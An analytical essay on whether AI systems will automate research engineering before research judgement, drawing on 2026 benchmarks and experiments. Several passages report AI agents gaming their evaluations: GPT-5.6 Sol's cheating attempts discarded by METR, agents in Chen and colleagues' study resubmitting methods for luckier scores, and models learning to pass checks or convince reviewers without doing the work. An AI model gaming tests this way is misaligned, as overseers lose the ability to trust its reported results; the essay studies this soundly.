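1. Execution is separable from judgement. Execution means building, running and debugging experiments, while judgement means deciding which problems, experiments and results deserve effort.
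2. Execution has checkable results. A program passes its tests or fails them, so developers can reward an AI system automatically for getting it right.
3. Judgement gets slow and noisy feedback. A research direction may take months to pay off, and luck affects whether it does.
4. This difference in feedback is big enough to put a substantial gap between an automated engineer and an automated scientist.

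The order could be right even if the gap is small. If developers found a good way to train judgement, for example, engineering might still be automated first, but only by a few months.

### Execution without judgement

If engineering skill and research judgement are separable, an AI system could have one without the other. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested roughly this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, working with the researchers behind two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other is about detecting when the tabular data given to a model has drifted from what the model expects. For each paper, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and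 GPUs for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and the original authors then graded the result as reviewers.

The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and wrote code to reproduce their results. People stepped in only to patch the software around the model, allow an extra day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted the outcome had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

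The original authors nevertheless gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first ideas were similar to their own early approaches, but the agents went wrong in testing these ideas. The agents used small datasets, mostly synthetic or hand-picked, treated a null result as a refutation, and moved on to something less ambitious. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that, although they had more than half of their budget for model use left at the end. In the project on tables, the agent tried several ways of detecting a shift, found that none worked, and argued that no such detector could exist.

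This is good evidence that execution and judgement can be separated, but the division doesn't exactly match the one between research engineers and research scientists. Whoever builds an experiment usually helps choose the data, and here that choice determined whether a promising idea survived. The premise therefore holds best for experiments that somebody else has specified in detail.

Some of the failures also had little to do with judgement. An agent that works for days fills its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, so its software periodically replaces the history with a summary. Kirgis and colleagues think this is partly why their agents stopped following instructions, such as the page limit and the rules about how long to explore. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on programming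 tasks that came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three. In real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent that has lost the instruction to explore for two days will look rash, but better handling of its memory might fix that without any improvement in its judgement.

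Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although this agent found a more realistic dataset and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

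OpenAI has used GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train Luna, a smaller model in the same family. According to The Decoder, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" asking it to find the right training settings, pick suitable GPUs, start the training script and check the run. These tasks are all execution, so the same model could help train a commercial product and still make little progress on an open question. METR (2026) did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research. By July 2026, no GPT-5.6 model had met OpenAI's own standard for an automated engineer either. OpenAI stated in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none reached its High threshold for self-improvement, which it defines by comparison with a mid-career research engineer.

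### Learning judgement by doing the engineering

A researcher who has spent years debugging training runs develops a sense of which results look wrong and which ideas will be hard to build. If judgement is mostly a by-product of engineering, an AI system that did all the engineering would also acquire judgement, and research judgement would be automated soon after engineering. Chan and colleagues raise the related worry that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. In that case, a company that used AI for engineering and relied on people for judgement would be unstable, because the people would slowly get worse at judging.

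Current models don't seem to learn much from experience while they work. Epoch AI had frontier models play the complex game *Earthborne Rangers* 10 or 30 times in a row, encouraging them to take notes and telling them to aim for the best score on the last fifth of the games. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved very little and stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21. A game is only a loose analogy for research, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment similarly received many rounds of critical reviews without rethinking their approach.

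This reply only covers what a model learns from its own notes. A developer can also train a model on records of thousands of past projects, which changes the model itself. A company whose agents do its engineering will have plenty of these records. Engineering experience could therefore still produce judgement, but only if the developer deliberately trains for it.

### Training on checkable results

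METR's RE-Bench consists of seven problems in machine-learning research engineering. Each is scored automatically, and the agent tries to get the highest score it can. METR gave human experts eight hours on the same kind of problem. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sets the threshold for success at the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised the threshold slightly.

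Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists success rates taken from METR's published records, including these:

| Model | Success rate on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores almost as high as this measure allows, though matching an average expert's working day is a modest standard. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than the older GPT-5, so the results probably depend on chance or on the software around the model as well as on ability.

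*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a whole project. An agent has to replicate each of 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference from scratch, without looking at the authors' code. An author of each paper helped write its marking scheme, and the schemes contain 8,316 separate requirements in total. Each requirement concerns code development (does the code look correct?), execution (did it run?) or result match (do the results agree with the paper's?).

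Agents therefore get credit for partial progress. Suppose the scheme for one finding has three equally weighted requirements, one of each type. An agent that writes and runs the right code but gets a result that contradicts the paper scores 67% on that finding. So a PaperBench score of 60% doesn't mean the agent replicated 60% of the findings.

In April 2025, the best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. In October 2026, Salle and colleagues reported scores of about 60% for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, none of which was the newest model by then. Their test used only three papers, which may not be the three the PhDs attempted, and left out runs that produced no valid submission. AI has probably overtaken the PhDs on this kind of work, but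 these scores don't prove it.

The table compares what the two benchmarks ask for with Epoch AI's six categories.

| Category | RE-Bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Missing, because METR sets the goal | Missing, because the paper sets the question |
| Design | Finding ways to raise the score | Filling in details the paper leaves out |
| Build | Covered | Covered |
| Run | Small runs | Small runs (agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average in 2025) |
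| Analyze | Reading one's own scores | Comparing results with the paper's |
| Communicate | Missing | Missing |

Neither benchmark includes keeping a large cluster working or rescuing a run that has lasted weeks, so even an excellent score reflects only part of the engineer's job.

Anthropic's test of speeding up training code is narrower still, but it shows how quickly AI can improve at a task with a fixed goal and fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world gain, because the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The increase between models on the same test, about 17-fold in eleven months, is more informative.

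An AI system trained with rewards for passing automatic checks can learn to pass them without doing the work. After METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts from its evaluation, it had no data left for several long tasks.

Much engineering, like research judgement, has no ready-made check. For example, a bug that started all of SmolLM3's processors from the same random seed didn't cause a crash. OpenAI's agents succeeded more often at analysis than at building research infrastructure, contrary to the usual argument that engineering will be automated first, although OpenAI counted only tasks with a clear outcome. Both jobs include some tasks with checkable results and some without, so developers can probably train AI on some analysis sooner than on some engineering.

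### Comparing research decisions

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement by comparing the next steps chosen by models and researchers. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments at which the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked them to propose the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. It chose the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

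These percentages make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researcher had chosen badly. If each moment offered one good direction and one bad one, and the researcher took the bad one, a coin toss would do better than the researcher half the time, about as often as Opus 4.5 did (51%). Real research offers more than two directions, so Opus 4.5's result may well reflect some judgement, but it doesn't mean that the model was as good as the researchers.

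Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a share *p* of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher in about 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of them. The model would match the researcher, winning half the comparisons, only if about 68% of the researcher's decisions were detours.

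The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. The rise is a little over twice the standard error for a sample of this size, so it probably isn't only chance. But a Claude judge might share some of the newer Claude's preferences, which would exaggerate the improvement.

A whole project involves a long chain of such decisions. Anthropic's experiment on weaker models supervising stronger ones covered such a chain. Its results were measured on a scale from the weak model's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week, and the Claude agents closed 97%. If the scale ran from 60% to 80%, the humans would have brought the strong model to 64.6% and the agents would have brought it to 79.4%.

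The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. If each researcher worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours as the researchers. The bigger limitation is that people had set the problem and the scoring, so the agents didn't have to decide what evidence would settle the question. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment went wrong in making that decision.

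### Replacing judgement with search

A system with poor judgement might still find good ideas by trying many of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in small language models. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received its score on several safety benchmarks.

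For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The people never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, so the comparison is lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the human results were easy to beat. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points above the methods' true performance.

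Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets performed about equally well, and they conclude that current agents may not need direction from experienced researchers. The result may only show that the starting point matters little when another attempt takes just half an hour, since the agents were free to drop the human idea after a fair try. The agents' search wasn't especially broad either. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, taken from the existing literature. Across the ten problems, teams that explored more widely didn't score higher.

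How far this goes depends mostly on how much compute each attempt takes. At half an hour each on one GPU, 150 attempts take 75 GPU-hours. If each attempt needed 1,000 GPUs for a week, they would take about 25 million GPU-hours, and somebody would have to pick the few worth running. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on problems that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

A team can search with small experiments and apply what it finds to large models if the results carry over. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of training an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But the result of Anthropic's supervision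 experiment carried over less well, and nobody can tell in advance which findings will carry over.

Search also needs a score that reliably measures progress. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents tried as cheating, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The questions that Kirgis and colleagues set had no score to raise, but they say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open questions like these. If most of it consists of improving well-defined scores, search could replace a lot of the judgement that researchers now supply.

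### Training judgement directly

Anthropic suggests that research taste "might be just another AI capability", which AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. To train research taste, developers need feedback on judgement, and more of that feedback exists than people usually assume.

The research literature, for instance, contains thousands of comparisons between methods. A developer can describe two ideas to a model, ask which one did better, and check the answer against the published results without running an experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing at this. A purpose-built system reached 63.6% accuracy in a test of how well it generalised, and Chan and colleagues note that such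 predictions by AI have in some cases beaten those of human experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training models with only 8 billion parameters for the same task, using a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards.

A predictor that picks the better of two ideas 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for chance, is useful when each experiment is expensive. But someone must first choose the goal and narrow the options to two, which may be harder.

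*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets a more open task. A model is given a field's papers up to a certain date and proposes up to five ideas, each of which counts as a success if later papers pursue it. The small open model Qwen2.5 scored higher than GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were also broader, and a forecast as broad as "improve long-context training" is bound to come true. Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much of Qwen2.5's lead came from this breadth. Even a precise forecast that comes true shows only that the model can predict what will be popular, not that it can judge what is worth doing.

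*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct attempt to train judgement. Its 27-billion-parameter model, Faraday, makes the research decisions and instructs a much larger model, GPT-5.5, to write the code. Each task is to replicate one figure from a published paper, without seeing the original, in an hour and on a seventh of a GPU. This is often too little for the full experiment, so Faraday has to decide on a smaller version that is still faithful. No automatic test can grade that decision, so Falck and colleagues had an AI judge score each attempt against a marking scheme and trained Faraday on the scores. The scheme covers, for example, whether the experiment tests the original paper's claim.

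Faraday outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in 60% of cases on tasks it hadn't trained on, taken from papers that apply AI to other sciences. This is notable because shrinking an experiment without spoiling it is close to what the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did badly. It also supports the premise that judgement and execution are separable, since Falck and colleagues improved one model's decisions without changing the model that wrote the code.

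The main reason for caution is that the same kind of AI judge supplied both the training scores and the final comparison. Human experts also preferred Faraday's attempts, but they were comparing attempts on which the judge had already favoured Faraday.

AI reviewers could be another source of feedback. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the original authors later pointed out. This suggests that models can recognise poor research before they can do good research. If so, a developer could reward agents for work that passes review. But the reviewer saw only bad papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have accepted a good one.

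All of these methods train a model on a substitute for good judgement. Leaderboards and replication tasks don't test whether the original question was sensible, and a reviewer's approval is only as reliable as the reviewer's own judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI safety research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and that automating them would produce systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A model trained on the approval of reviewers who miss these errors could get better at convincing them without getting better at research.

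The claim that feedback on research judgement is slow and noisy is therefore partly wrong. Developers can get quick feedback on small decisions, such as which of two methods to try or how to scale an experiment down. They get much less feedback on which problem to work on for the next year.

### How long the gap might be

The evidence that engineering is automated before research judgement is stronger than the evidence for a substantial gap between the two. By mid-2026, agents could do the engineering for a small research project and still fail to answer its research question. But none of these experiments measures how long after engineering research judgement would be automated.

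Progress on RE-Bench gives a very rough idea of how fast such a gap could close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), released in October 2024, succeeded 9% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% about 16 months later. If AI improved as fast at open-ended research, which it now does poorly, it could do it well within a year or two. Progress may be slower because the feedback is worse. Two rejected papers are also too few to establish a trend.

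An automated engineer would also help to shorten the delay between automating engineering and automating research judgement, because training models in research judgement is a research problem that needs a lot of engineering. If solving it would take four years at today's pace, and automated engineering doubled the pace, it would take two. The saving would be smaller if the useful lessons came mostly from large projects, since faster coding doesn't shorten a months-long training run.

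The answer also depends on what people expect of an automated engineer. A system that only builds what somebody has specified could arrive years before an automated scientist. One that must also notice when a good-looking result is wrong needs some of the scientist's judgement, so it would probably arrive later and less far ahead of the scientist.
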